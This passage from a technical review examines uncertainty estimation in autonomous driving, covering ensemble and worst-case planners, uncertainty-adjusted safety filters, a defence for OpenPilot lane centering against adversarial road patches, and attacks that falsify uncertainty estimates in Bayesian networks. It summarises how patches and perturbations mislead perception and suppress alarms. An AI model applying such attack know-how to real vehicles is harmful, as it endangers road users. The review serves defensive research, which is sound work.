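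The test had 25 routes with moving cars and pedestrians, and Tai and colleagues ran each set-up three times.

| Images given to the policy | Drives completed (%) | Distance between collisions with cars (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Original rainy image | 14.7 | 0.56 |
| One version, older translation network | 44.0 | 0.75 |
| One version, new translation network | 50.1 | 1.78 |
| Three versions in random styles | 54.7 | 0.61 |
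| Three versions, one per training condition | 60.0 | 2.04 |

Redrawing the image once accounted for most of the improvement. Using three versions instead of one raised completion by about ten percentage points, or seven drives in 75, which could be due to chance. With random styles, the car also hit other cars about three times as often per kilometre as with a single version. Tai and colleagues did not try averaging the three actions or picking one at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

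A policy without uncertainty completed none of the drives with the original images and 34.7% with the older translation network. But Tai and colleagues took those figures from an earlier paper and relaxed the time limit for their own, more cautious policy, which makes its completion rates look better by comparison. Their translation network had also trained on images of the same heavy rain, whereas it would not have trained on images of a new kind of lens damage.

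### When the most certain action is the wrong one

Choosing the action with the lowest uncertainty and choosing by the worst case can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a car ahead is braking in the rain and is visible in only two of the three redrawn images. In those two, the policy brakes hard, with a standard deviation of 0.3 because drivers in the training data braked by different amounts. In the third, the road looks empty and the policy doesn't brake, with a standard deviation of 0.05 because drivers on empty roads behave much alike. The car would therefore not brake under the lowest-uncertainty rule, but would brake under the worst-case rule.

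A worst-case rule would check each action against all three versions and reject driving on, since it leads to a collision in two of them. If the network draws a nonexistent car in one version, the worst-case rule selects braking, while the lowest-uncertainty rule may well not. The worst-case rule is therefore more prone to needless braking, and the lowest-uncertainty rule is more prone to missing hazards. They select the same action when the versions agree, or when the most certain version is also the one in which caution is needed.

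Nobody appears to have compared the two rules directly. RIP's best-case planner is a rough stand-in for Tai's rule, because it picks the path with the highest score from any single model. It completed 3 of the 50 roundabout drives, compared with 21 for the worst-case planner.

Both rules fail if all the models or images share an error. If model 3 in the roundabout example also scored plan A at −1, the worst-case and averaging rules would both choose A, the variance would be zero and AdaRIP would not trigger a request for help. The worst-case rule needs at least one model to give a bad plan a very low score. Models trained in the same town have the same gaps in their training data. The models' predictions can also agree when none of them has the information needed to predict the outcome, as Haklidir found with hidden vehicles. Tai's three images share even more because they are all generated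 from the same content. If the network loses a pedestrian when it produces that content, the pedestrian is missing from all three images.

### Tightening the safety margin as uncertainty rises

A planner can also use uncertainty to decide how strictly to enforce a safety rule. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes RUDC, a system that does this while crossing simulated intersections without traffic lights. RUDC combines a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a filter that corrects the policy's actions when they would bring the car too close to something.

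The uncertainty estimate comes from five networks that each predict a range of possible future rewards. RUDC looks at the worst quarter of each range and combines two quantities, the networks' disagreement about its average and the spread within it. The result, σ, goes into the filter's constraint, which in simplified form is

Δh + α·h + w + δ(σ) ≥ 0

Here h is the squared distance to an obstacle minus the required squared distance, and Δh is the predicted change in h over the next step. The term α·h lets the car approach faster while the gap is still large, and w is a learned correction for prediction errors. A positive δ loosens the constraint and a negative δ tightens it.

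RUDC sets δ to zero at the 95th percentile of uncertainty and makes it fall twice as fast beyond the 97.5th. If those percentiles were 10 and 12, with a gain of 1, δ would be +6 at an uncertainty of 4, −2 at 12 and −6 at 14. The filter is therefore looser than it would be without the uncertainty term for about 95% of the uncertainty values used to set these limits. The formula doesn't support the paper's claim that the adjustment keeps the filter's safety guarantee. When h is zero and no correction applies, a positive δ allows h to become negative, so the car may come closer than the required distance.

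Li and colleagues tested RUDC in normal traffic and in a left turn through denser traffic. The table shows the percentage of attempts with each outcome for one of the two filter designs they tried. "Stuck" means the car ran out of time, and "violation" covers collisions and broken traffic rules.

| | Normal: success | Normal: stuck | Normal: violation | Dense: success | Dense: stuck | Dense: violation |
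|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 89.4 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 83.3 | 1.2 | 15.5 |
| Fixed filter | 9.2 | 86.2 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 88.1 | 3.4 |
| RUDC | 92.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 86.3 | 5.8 | 7.9 |

RUDC had about half as many violations as the policy without a filter. In dense traffic it had more than twice as many as the fixed filter, which avoided violations mostly by leaving the car stuck. RUDC's main benefit, as with the warning flag at the junction, was that the car could move.

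It is unclear how much of this benefit depends on uncertainty, because Li and colleagues did not test a filter that was looser by a constant amount, which might also have got the car moving. They found that five networks worked better than three and that seven or ten brought no consistent improvement. The whole system averaged 22 milliseconds per decision and always took less than 60.

RUDC gets the positions and speeds of other vehicles from the simulator rather than from camera images, and it treats the positions as correct. Its uncertainty is about how well the policy's decision will turn out. If a camera-based system missed a car, the filter would have no constraint for that car, however strict the other constraints were.

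### Unfamiliar inputs and actual harm

Tightening a margin or asking for help makes sense only if high uncertainty goes with worse performance. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, tested this link on a simulated robot arm doing household tasks, not on cars. The arm's vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

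Their method needs only one trained policy. It compares the policy's internal features for a new input with stored features from the training demonstrations, and the uncertainty rises from nearly 0 to 1 with distance from them. With one stored example, the formula is approximately

u = 1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the two sets of features and ℓ is a scale set in advance. At a distance of 0.1ℓ the uncertainty is 0.01, at ℓ it is 0.63 and at 2ℓ it is 0.98. Computing the score was up to about 50 times faster than with an ensemble of two policies, which would reduce the cost that *Mimir* objects to.

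Keller and colleagues changed the inputs in 17 ways, including dimmer light, a displaced camera and reworded instructions. They measured how often a changed input received a higher uncertainty than an unchanged one, where 50% is chance. Their best uncertainty score averaged 86% on this measure, and the ensemble averaged 80%. Changes that were easier to detect tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79.

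The score did not always match the effect on the robot's success rate, which matters for any system that acts on such a score. With mild random noise on the images, the score for the wrist camera alone was higher than for the clean image 82% of the time, but the robot's success rate did not fall. The scores for the whole policy rose less reliably, 58–59% of the time. Some changes that the best score detected almost perfectly lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the robot fail completely. Changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points. A car that acted on a similar score might brake for harmless sensor noise and react too weakly to an obstacle in an unusual place.

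In a separate test, Keller and colleagues compared each task's average uncertainty with the robot's success on it. Their uncertainty scores had rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.77, but counting each task's training demonstrations gave 0.82. The scores mostly reflected which tasks had little or no training data. Predicting which attempts at the same task would fail was much harder. CARNOVEL's roundabouts resemble the easier problem, since that type of road was missing from training, while a dirty lens on a familiar street is closer to the harder one.

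Keller and colleagues also tested whether handing uncertain cases to a second policy, the supervisor, improves the outcome. The supervisor had trained on the same kinds of input changes and succeeded 71% of the time across the changed inputs, compared with 58% for the original policy. Choosing which cases to hand over by uncertainty gave 46% of the improvement over random selection that choosing with perfect hindsight would have given.

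The benefit depended heavily on the type of problem. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in half of the attempts and the original policy in none. With the target object partly hidden, the supervisor did 9 points worse, and a displaced camera hurt both policies about equally. All of these handovers happened before the robot started to move. Keller and colleagues did not test whether the score gives enough warning during a task or how many false alarms it raises, and both would matter in a moving car.

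## Lane centering when a road patch misleads the camera

Lane centering steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane, so a warning about bad perception has to come early enough to correct the steering. Jiao and colleagues built a defence for OpenPilot that reacts when the network's confidence falls during a drive, and they tested it against a patch on the road that makes the car drift out of its lane. In simulation, the defence cut the largest sideways deviation from 0.8–1.2 metres to 0.1–0.4 metres. The defence has several parts, and the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from estimating uncertainty.

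### A dirty patch and a bent lane

Early attacks on lane centering used false lane lines. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes two cases in which a Tesla Model S followed lines made of stickers or projected light. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attack can also work on a road with normal, clearly visible lane lines. The attack uses a patch that looks to a driver like a dirty road repair but makes OpenPilot's network detect lane lines that bend to one side.

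Sato and colleagues calculate that a single bad frame can move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 72 km/h, because the car limits how fast the steering can turn. But the patch stays in view for many frames, so these small movements add up.

In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, the patch pushed the car out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time, in about 0.9 seconds on average. Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car drifted 0.735 metres on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, in less than 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time.

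They also tested a real Toyota Camry by feeding the effect of a simulated attack into the lane detector's output, rather than placing a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same lane detector. The collision warning came on in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated.

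Sato and colleagues applied five filters to the camera image, including blurring and compression, to try to block the attack. At settings that left normal driving unaffected, the attack still succeeded 99–100% of the time. This is a reason to look for a defence in the later steps, where the system plans a path and steers.

### Why the confidence weights made matters worse

OpenPilot's planner at the time weighted the lane lines by confidence, so it relied more on the network's predicted path when that confidence fell. This is reasonable when the paint is worn but the network can still detect where the road goes.

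Liang, Jiao and colleagues simulated a car approaching a road patch in *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*, a preliminary study for the defence. The patch began 40 metres down the road. Confidence in both lane lines dropped sharply when the car was at about 30 metres, before it had reached the patch or started to drift. With no patch, or one too weak to work, confidence stayed almost constant.

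The planner responded to the drop by relying more on the predicted path, which also bent to the left. Suppose the detected lines put the lane's centre 0.3 metres too far left and the predicted path is 1 metre too far left. The blended path is 0.37 metres off if the lines have a weight of 0.9, and 0.79 metres off if their weight falls to 0.3. The predicted path was a poor backup because it came from the same network and the same image as the lines.

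The weights caused only part of the error. In the frame that Liang and colleagues show, the lane lines also lean left, so a planner with fixed weights would have steered left too. They did not test one, so it is unknown how much error the weights added.

The early drop in confidence is a good alarm for an automatic system but comes too late for most drivers. At 20 metres per second, the car covers the last 10 metres before the patch in half a second. Sato and colleagues' attack needed another 0.9 seconds on average, which gives a driver about 1.4 seconds to react. Those figures come from different tests, but the total is well short of a 2.5-second reaction time.

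### The defence, from alarm to brakes

The alarm combines the confidence in the left line, l, and the right line, r, into one value:

c = l + r − l·r

If the confidence in both lane lines is 0.3, c is 0.51. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, c is 0.91, so the alarm triggers only when confidence in both lines drops. When c falls below a threshold, the system switches to more cautious planning.

It then runs a second perception network 20 times with Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 20%. For each of 192 points along a lane line, it adds the epistemic and aleatoric variances, which were usually similar in size. The total rose near the patch and with distance ahead of the car.

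Next, the system moves each lane line inward by one standard deviation. If the lines are 1.8 metres to either side and the standard deviation is 0.3 metres, the usable lane shrinks from 3.6 to 3 metres. The uncertainty grows with distance, so the two shifted lines usually meet further ahead and enclose a roughly triangular area. The system then fits a curve to each shifted line, giving more weight to points with low aleatoric uncertainty, which are mostly the near ones.

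The planner computes a cautious path from the two bounds, with more weight on the line that has less uncertainty. It then mixes this path with OpenPilot's original one:

path = (1 − c) · cautious path + c · original path

When c is 0.3, combining a cautious path that is 0.1 metres off with an original path that is 0.8 metres off gives a path that is 0.31 metres off. Low confidence now moves the car away from the bent path, whereas in the original planner low confidence moved the car towards it.

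The system also stores the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds. During an alarm, it plans from the one with the highest confidence. This can get it through a brief disturbance, such as a few frames of glare.

The steering controller plans several steps ahead and chooses the steering with the lowest total cost. Jiao and colleagues added a cost that rises as the car gets closer to either bound. It is proportional to e^(−2d), where d is the car's distance inside the bound in metres. This factor is 0.05 at 1.5 metres inside the bound, 0.67 at 0.2 metres inside, and 2.7 at half a metre outside. The car can therefore cross a bound if the other costs are high enough.

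Finally, while confidence stays below the threshold, the car brakes until it reaches a minimum speed. Jiao and colleagues don't give values for the threshold, the braking rate or the minimum speed.

The paper's pseudocode contradicts this description in places. In the path calculation, the branches are reversed, so the original path applies when confidence is low and the cautious one when it is high. The text has the opposite rule in several places, and only that rule makes sense as a defence. In the main loop, the remembered frame's confidence replaces the current frame's before the system decides whether to brake, so one good frame in memory could delay braking by about 0.3 seconds. The preprint by Jiao and colleagues doesn't have this problem, but its braking formula has "min" where the published version has "max", which would immediately drop the target speed to the minimum or below.

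The formula for the cautious path also seems incomplete. It takes a weighted average of the positions of the two bounds, so unequal weights pull the path away from the middle of the lane. With lines 1.8 metres to either side and standard deviations of 0.6 metres on the left and 0.2 on the right, the path would run 0.9 metres right of centre, far enough for the car to leave a highway lane. The test results show no such offset, so either the two lines had similar uncertainty or the program first shifted each line to the lane's centre, a step the paper doesn't mention.

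### Results in simulation and on recorded images

Jiao and colleagues ran OpenPilot in closed loop in the LGSVL driving simulator at a target speed of 20 metres per second. They varied where the patch began and what share of its pixels the attack could alter. The table gives the reduction in the car's largest sideways deviation, compared with the original OpenPilot.

| Share of patch altered | Patch at 40 m | Patch at 80 m | Patch at 120 m |
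|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59% | 67% | 76% |
| 75% | 66% | 91% | 82% |
| 50% | 55% | 77% | 72% |
| 25% | 61% | 66% | 66% |

The reduction averaged 70% overall. It averaged 61% with the patch at 40 metres, 75% at 80 metres and 74% at 120 metres. The share of altered pixels had no consistent effect. The paper doesn't mention repeat runs, so some of the differences between test conditions may be due to chance.

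The remaining deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 metres keeps the car inside a highway lane. Lanes on local roads are narrower, and by Sato and colleagues' figures a car leaves one after deviating 0.285 metres, so the largest deviations would still count as successful attacks there.

In the other test, the system drove on recorded images of a straight four-lane highway. A motion model calculated where the car would go, and the program adjusted each image to match the new position. With a patch on the road, the original OpenPilot drifted more than 1.5 metres. The defence reduced the largest deviation by 66.8%, to about half a metre. Without a patch, both versions stayed in the centre of the lane.

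The defence processed about 20 frames a second, OpenPilot's normal rate. That leaves 50 milliseconds per frame for all 20 dropout runs, or 2.5 milliseconds each if they run one after another. Jiao and colleagues don't name the computer they used, so it is unclear whether the hardware in a car could match that speed.

### What each part contributed

Braking is the easiest part of the defence to assess separately. In the test on recorded images, Jiao and colleagues could not readily change the car's speed, so the 66.8% reduction must have come almost entirely from the other parts. The defence can therefore work without braking. The average reduction in simulation, where the car could brake, was similar at 70%, but the two tests differ too much to show that braking added nothing. Braking doesn't necessarily reduce the drift, since a car with its wheels at a given angle follows roughly the same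 curve at any speed, but it does give the system more images per metre of road and the driver more time.

Jiao and colleagues tested the memory separately on the recorded images. It reduced the drift further, but they show this only in a graph. The memory can't account for most of the protection in the simulator if the patches there were as long as the 96-metre one in their example. A car at 20 metres per second takes nearly five seconds to cross that patch, but after about a third of a second every frame in memory shows the patch.

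The remaining explanations are the uncertainty estimate and the new planning rules, which Jiao and colleagues did not test separately. Moving both lane lines inward by the same amount doesn't change their midpoint, so the bounds alone can't correct two lines that have bent the same way. The correction may come from giving near points more weight, if the patch bends the far end of the lines most. The second network may also be less affected, because the patch was designed for the first. In either case, a fixed safety margin might have worked as well as an estimated one. A useful comparison would keep the alarm and the planning rules but replace the estimated variances with constants.

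The alarm uses OpenPilot's existing confidence scores and needs no dropout runs. It worked because the patches happened to lower those scores. Jiao and colleagues used Sato and colleagues' attack, whose patches were designed to bend the detected lane, and report no patch designed to also keep confidence high. The results therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the alarm. An attacker who does know might be able to suppress it.

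A later attack gives some reason to doubt the alarm, because a network that mistakes a false line for a real one may be quite confident in it. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), a newer OpenPilot device on a miniature road mistook bright shapes formed by shadows for lane markings and moved its estimate of the drivable lane between them.

### Emergency braking and drivers

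The 2021 tests had no driver and no separate emergency braking. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, added both to a simulation of OpenPilot 0.9.7. They simulated attacks by changing the model's outputs directly, without using actual patches. The changes were based on earlier attacks and altered the estimated distance to the car ahead, the curvature of the planned path, or both. Without protection, every attacked run ended in an accident.

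The table shows the percentage of accidents that each kind of protection prevented. The simulated driver reacts after 2.5 seconds.

| Protection | Curvature fault | Distance fault | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 48 | 40 | 69 |
| Emergency braking, own sensor | 41 | 100 | 42 |
| Emergency braking, corrupted data | 40 | 19 | 26 |
| Learned backup controller | 40 | 33 | 23 |
| Driver, command limits and braking with own sensor | 53 | 100 | 52 |

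Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident caused by a distance fault, but no combination prevented much more than half of those caused by a curvature fault. Braking helped with curvature faults only because a car ahead triggered it, so it would not have activated on an empty road like the one where Sato and colleagues set their attack. The learned backup controller did no better, even though it had access to correct sensor data.

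When both faults occurred together, the driver with emergency braking did worse than the driver alone. Chen and colleagues gave braking priority, so it overrode the driver's attempts to steer back into the lane. The 2021 defence also brakes and steers at once, but both commands come from one system, which may make them easier to coordinate.

Simulated drivers who responded in one second prevented 78% of the curvature accidents, compared with 40% for those who took 3.5 seconds. An earlier alarm could make up for some of the delay, though Chen and colleagues did not test one. The simulated drivers follow fixed rules, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well real people would do.

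OpenPilot had little safety margin even without an attack. In these attack-free tests, 12 of 120 runs ended in an accident, 10 of them when the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop. In another scenario, the OpenPilot car came within 7 centimetres of a lane line.

### Newer attacks and defences

An attack that fools a network doesn't always move the car. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), patches in the CARLA simulator changed the direction in which one driving model aimed but hardly changed the car's steering, even after the experimenters switched off the system's additional rules. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the complete driving system. Jiao and colleagues avoided this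 problem by measuring where the car went.

Patches can also cause accidents without pushing a car out of its lane. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four recent planners that generate candidate paths and score them. On one recorded NAVSIM drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners, but none left the road or drove the wrong way. Over the full set of drives, one planner lost at most 3.3% of its score. An alarm based on lane lines might miss this kind of attack because the lane detection could still be correct.

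Defences that repair the image or retrain the network have improved since 2020, but they have side effects. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested several on OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to the car ahead, though not on its lane detection. For cars within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 metres. Training on a mixture of attacks reduced this to 6 metres, but the retrained model underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres away by an average of 43 metres when the images contained plain random noise. Repairing images with a generative model reduced the error to 5 metres but took one to two seconds per image. The 2021 defence had the advantage of leaving normal driving to the original network.

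Jiao and colleagues' 2021 defence would no longer fit OpenPilot because it modifies the blending of lane lines and the controller. OpenPilot's developer, Comma.ai, explains in *openpilot 0.11* that it began shipping models that did not refer to lane lines in 2021 and replaced the hand-coded controllers in 2025. In the current model, described in *Lao Siji* (2026), a vision network with 353 million parameters feeds a second network that outputs the plan directly. A modern version of the defence would have to estimate uncertainty in the plan itself.

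Steering is still a weak point. *Lao Siji* adapts this model to follow a navigation route and reports that, before further closed-loop training, steering failures accounted for most of the scenes that scored zero. Since the original model can't take a route as input, some of these failures may be navigation errors rather than lane-keeping errors.

### Lane keeping without an attacker

Lane keeping in production cars also fails without an attack. *OpenLKA* (2025) collected 389 hours of driving from 62 production models, including in bad weather and on roads with worn markings. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) analyses such data and finds that faded lines, low contrast between paint and road, and sharp curves are the main individual factors in failures, and that certain combinations make failure much more likely.

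Faded lines and low contrast probably lower a network's confidence too, so an alarm like the one from 2021 could catch some of these failures. But it could also brake the car on every worn stretch of road that the car would otherwise have handled safely. Jiao and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and the recorded road they used to check normal driving was a straight highway.

Lane departures on sharp curves may be harder to catch. The same analysis finds that production systems tend to drift towards the outside of a bend, in proportion to its curvature. A car that detects the lines correctly but steers too wide can leave the lane while its confidence in the lines stays high.

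## Attacks that falsify the uncertainty estimate

Jiao and colleagues did not test their lane-centering alarm against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the perturbation to get past it. Researchers have mostly studied such attacks on small image classifiers, where perturbations that both cause an error and hide the uncertainty are easy to find. It is much less clear whether they would work on a moving car.

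### Rising uncertainty under a simple attack

Much of this research uses Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over possible weights instead of a single value for each weight. They average their predictions over many random draws from that distribution. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation.

In an early study, *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) concluded that uncertainty could help to detect attacks. They attacked four kinds of Bayesian network, including one with dropout, on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They used the one-step gradient attack, computed on the average of 100 draws. Accuracy fell quickly as the attack got stronger, but all three of their uncertainty measures rose. The measures also rose when the attack images came from a separate, ordinary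 network.

They designed their attack only to change the predicted digit, not to keep uncertainty low. It also took just one step, which may explain much of the result. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, describe how the variance between draws grows as an attack pushes a prediction towards a wrong class, then shrinks after the prediction flips and the wrong class takes over. Suppose nine of ten dropout draws give the label "car" and one gives "road". The variance of that vote is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. It rises to 0.25 when the draws split evenly, and falls back to 0.09 when nine of them give "road". A weak attack can leave the network near the even split, where uncertainty is highest, while a stronger one pushes it further, to a confident wrong answer.

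Ledda and colleagues also recount how one early defence failed. A detector from 2017 used dropout variance to catch 96% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Other researchers then designed an attack that also lowered the variance. It got past the detector 98% of the time but needed notably large perturbations.

### Wrong answers with low uncertainty

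Hiding the uncertainty doesn't always take a larger perturbation. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, searched for the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier about 95% confident in the wrong answer without raising its uncertainty above its level on the original input. They compared this with the smallest change needed for the confident error alone. For telling a 3 from an 8, the average size of the change was 0.030 with the uncertainty condition and 0.029 without it. For telling a 1 from a 9, it was 0.053 in both cases.

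They computed these changes on a Gaussian process classifier, whose uncertainty varies smoothly enough to optimise against. The attack succeeded on every example, though the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. They then gave the altered images to a Bayesian neural network, which they had not used to compute the changes. It misclassified many of the images with high confidence and low uncertainty.

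By contrast, when a standard attack was computed on an ordinary network, the Bayesian network's uncertainty was still generally high on the images it got wrong. Its uncertainty was therefore informative against an attack that ignored uncertainty, but misleading against one that targeted another model's uncertainty. Each task had only two classes, and the classifier was trained on only 750 examples, so the results are limited evidence about a network that interprets whole street scenes.

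### Bayesian networks under stronger attacks

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Attacking Bayes*, with three data sets and four ways of training Bayesian networks. The training methods included dropout, a more recent approximation called function-space variational inference, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which comes closest to exact Bayesian inference but is too slow for large networks. The attacker knew the whole model and could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range on MNIST, 10% on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST changes are plainly visible, but a change of 8 levels is hard to notice.

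In ordinary prediction, the Bayesian networks got at least 92% of clean images right but less than 7% of the images from a 40-step attack. Ordinary networks did about as badly on the attacked images.

To test attack detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and had the system discard those it was most uncertain about. They averaged its accuracy on the remaining images over discard rates from 0 to 99%. If the network gets every attacked image wrong and every clean one right, a perfect detector scores 87.5 on this measure, random discarding scores 50, and a detector that always discards clean images first scores 12.5. The detection columns show these scores for three attacks, the last of which also lowers uncertainty.

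The last two columns cover shift detection, where half of the images come from a data set the network was not trained on, such as clothing for a network trained only on digits. The system should discard these images, but the attacker changes them to lower the network's uncertainty.

| Data and network | Detection: one step | Detection: 40 steps | Detection: also lowers uncertainty | Shift: no attack | Shift: attacked |
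|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, function-space | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

Uncertainty was still useful against the one-step attack, which fits the 2017 result. Under the 40-step attack, discarding predictions by uncertainty worked worse than discarding them at random for most of the networks, because they assigned lower uncertainty to their wrong answers than to their right ones. This happened even though the attack was designed only to reduce accuracy. The paper's claim that all methods came close to the worst possible score is too strong, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed above 50 on MNIST. However, that method has little use in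 driving because it is practical only for networks with a few hundred thousand weights.

The shift results matter most for planners such as RIP, which uses disagreement between models to recognise unfamiliar roads. Feng and colleagues showed that a small perturbation can make an unfamiliar image look more familiar than the training data, but they did not test ensembles of driving models.

### Why earlier tests looked better

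Several earlier papers had reported that Bayesian networks resist attacks. Feng and colleagues examined the published code for four of these papers and found that programming and design errors had made the attacks too weak. In two of the papers, networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under a 40-step attack. Correcting the errors reduced their accuracy to 2.2%, and reduced the accuracy of another type of Bayesian network from 93.8% to 0.07%.

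In all four papers, the attack code applied softmax to network outputs that were already probabilities. With two classes, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.73, which distorts the gradients that the attack follows. In some of the code, numerical overflow also set many gradients to zero, so the attack had no direction to move in. The fourth paper, which had reported that dropout uncertainty can reveal attacks on photographs of cats and dogs, also cropped its noisy comparison images wrongly and let information leak between test images. With these errors fixed, detection was no better than chance.

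A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Feng and colleagues recommend increasing the permitted perturbation until the model fails, and suspecting a flaw in the attack if it never does. They also recommend attacking everything the system relies on, including its uncertainty estimate.

### Raising and lowering the estimate

An attacker can also change the uncertainty estimate without changing the prediction. Ledda and colleagues distinguish two such attacks. An overconfidence attack lowers the estimate, so the system accepts doubtful predictions. An underconfidence attack raises it, so the system or its operator rejects good predictions. Their experiments cover overconfidence attacks.

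Their attack works on ensembles for the same reason it works on dropout. It moves every model's prediction towards the answer that already scores highest on average across the models, which lowers the variance between predictions. They expect estimates based on feature distance to be even easier to manipulate, because moving an input's features closer to those of any class also lowers the uncertainty. The score that Keller and colleagues computed for their robot arm may have the same weakness.

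In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) used attacks to both raise and lower a model's uncertainty estimate. They trained a small Bayesian network on MNIST and measured its predictive entropy, which is high when the predicted probabilities are spread over many classes. Without an attack, entropy was low for digits and high for images of letters, which the network had never seen. The attacks raised it for digits and lowered it for letters. At a total perturbation size of 0.5, the difference between the two sets almost vanished. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.018, or less than 5 levels out of 255.

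Raising entropy proved easier than lowering it. This makes sense for a classifier with ten classes, since an attacker can raise entropy just by making a clear prediction less clear, but has to produce a clear prediction from an ambiguous image to lower it. If the same holds for driving, an attacker could more easily make a car stop than make it overconfident.

### The junction under attack

In the go-or-wait example, going earns 10 points on a clear road and loses 100 if a car is hidden there. The informed policy goes only when the warning flag is off and earns 4.8 points per decision, while a policy without the flag always waits and earns 0.

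If an attacker keeps the flag off, the informed policy always goes and earns −12 points per decision, which is worse than the policy without a flag. Its collision rate rises from 2% of decisions to 20%. An attacker who keeps the flag off only when a car is hidden does slightly more damage. The policy then still waits in the 12% of cases where the flag is on but the road is clear, which lowers its average by another 1.2 points, to −13.2.

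If the attacker forces the flag on instead, the policy always waits, so it earns 0 and loses the 4.8 points the flag was worth.

| | Points per decision | Collisions (% of decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| No flag, always waits | 0 | 0 |
| Flag works | 4.8 | 2 |
| Attacker silences the flag | −12 | 20 |
| Attacker forces the flag on | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker silences the flag at random in a share s of decisions, the policy earns 4.8 − 16.8s on average, which beats always waiting as long as s is below about 29%. A designer who expects attacks to be rare could reasonably keep the flag. But an attacker can choose one junction and silence the flag there every time, and the average over all junctions is a poor guide to the risk at that one.

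### False confidence and needless stopping

A falsely low uncertainty estimate disables any of the car's precautions that depend on it. AdaRIP would not request help, SUPER-AD would favor a path across ground it wrongly scores as drivable, and the lane-centering alarm would not trigger. A driver who has learned that the car slows down when uncertainty is high might also take a steady speed to mean that nothing is wrong.

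A falsely high uncertainty estimate causes needless braking. In the example, waiting carries no penalty, but a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers its passengers and the drivers behind it. An attacker could also block a road by stopping one car after another. In a system that weights its sensors by their uncertainty, raising the camera's uncertainty would shift control to the other sensor, which would help an attacker who can manipulate that one.

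*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) produced both kinds of harm in closed-loop CARLA tests, but it falsified perception rather than an uncertainty estimate. The cars in these tests share laser-scanner data, and the attack makes other vehicles appear in the wrong place. On 9 of 12 clear roads, the victim car braked for no reason and lost an average of 52% of its speed within a second. When the attack made a stopped vehicle appear outside the victim's lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst run, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before impact. The paper's own detector flagged all 22 runs.

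An attacker can stop a car that reacts to damaged images without falsifying the uncertainty estimate. Shining a bright light into the camera makes its images unreliable, and a good estimator will correctly give high uncertainty. A more accurate estimate therefore doesn't prevent forced stops. The designer has to limit the harm they cause, for instance by slowing the car gradually, ignoring very brief disturbances and choosing where it stops.

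### AD²: interrupted images and an external detector

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) measured how image attacks affect complete driving systems in closed loop. The tests covered two driving agents, TransFuser and InterFuser, which also has a rule-based safety controller. The attacker could not query either agent or see its parameters.

Sahu and colleagues simulated three attacks. The first imitates sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. The second imitates electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips. The third is digital and adds faint patterns that an object detector mistakes for objects, changing each pixel by at most 4 or 8 levels. The agents processed 20 frames a second, and the attacks affected every frame, every 4th or every 11th. Without an attack, TransFuser had a driving score of 100 and InterFuser 74.2. The table shows their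 scores under attack.

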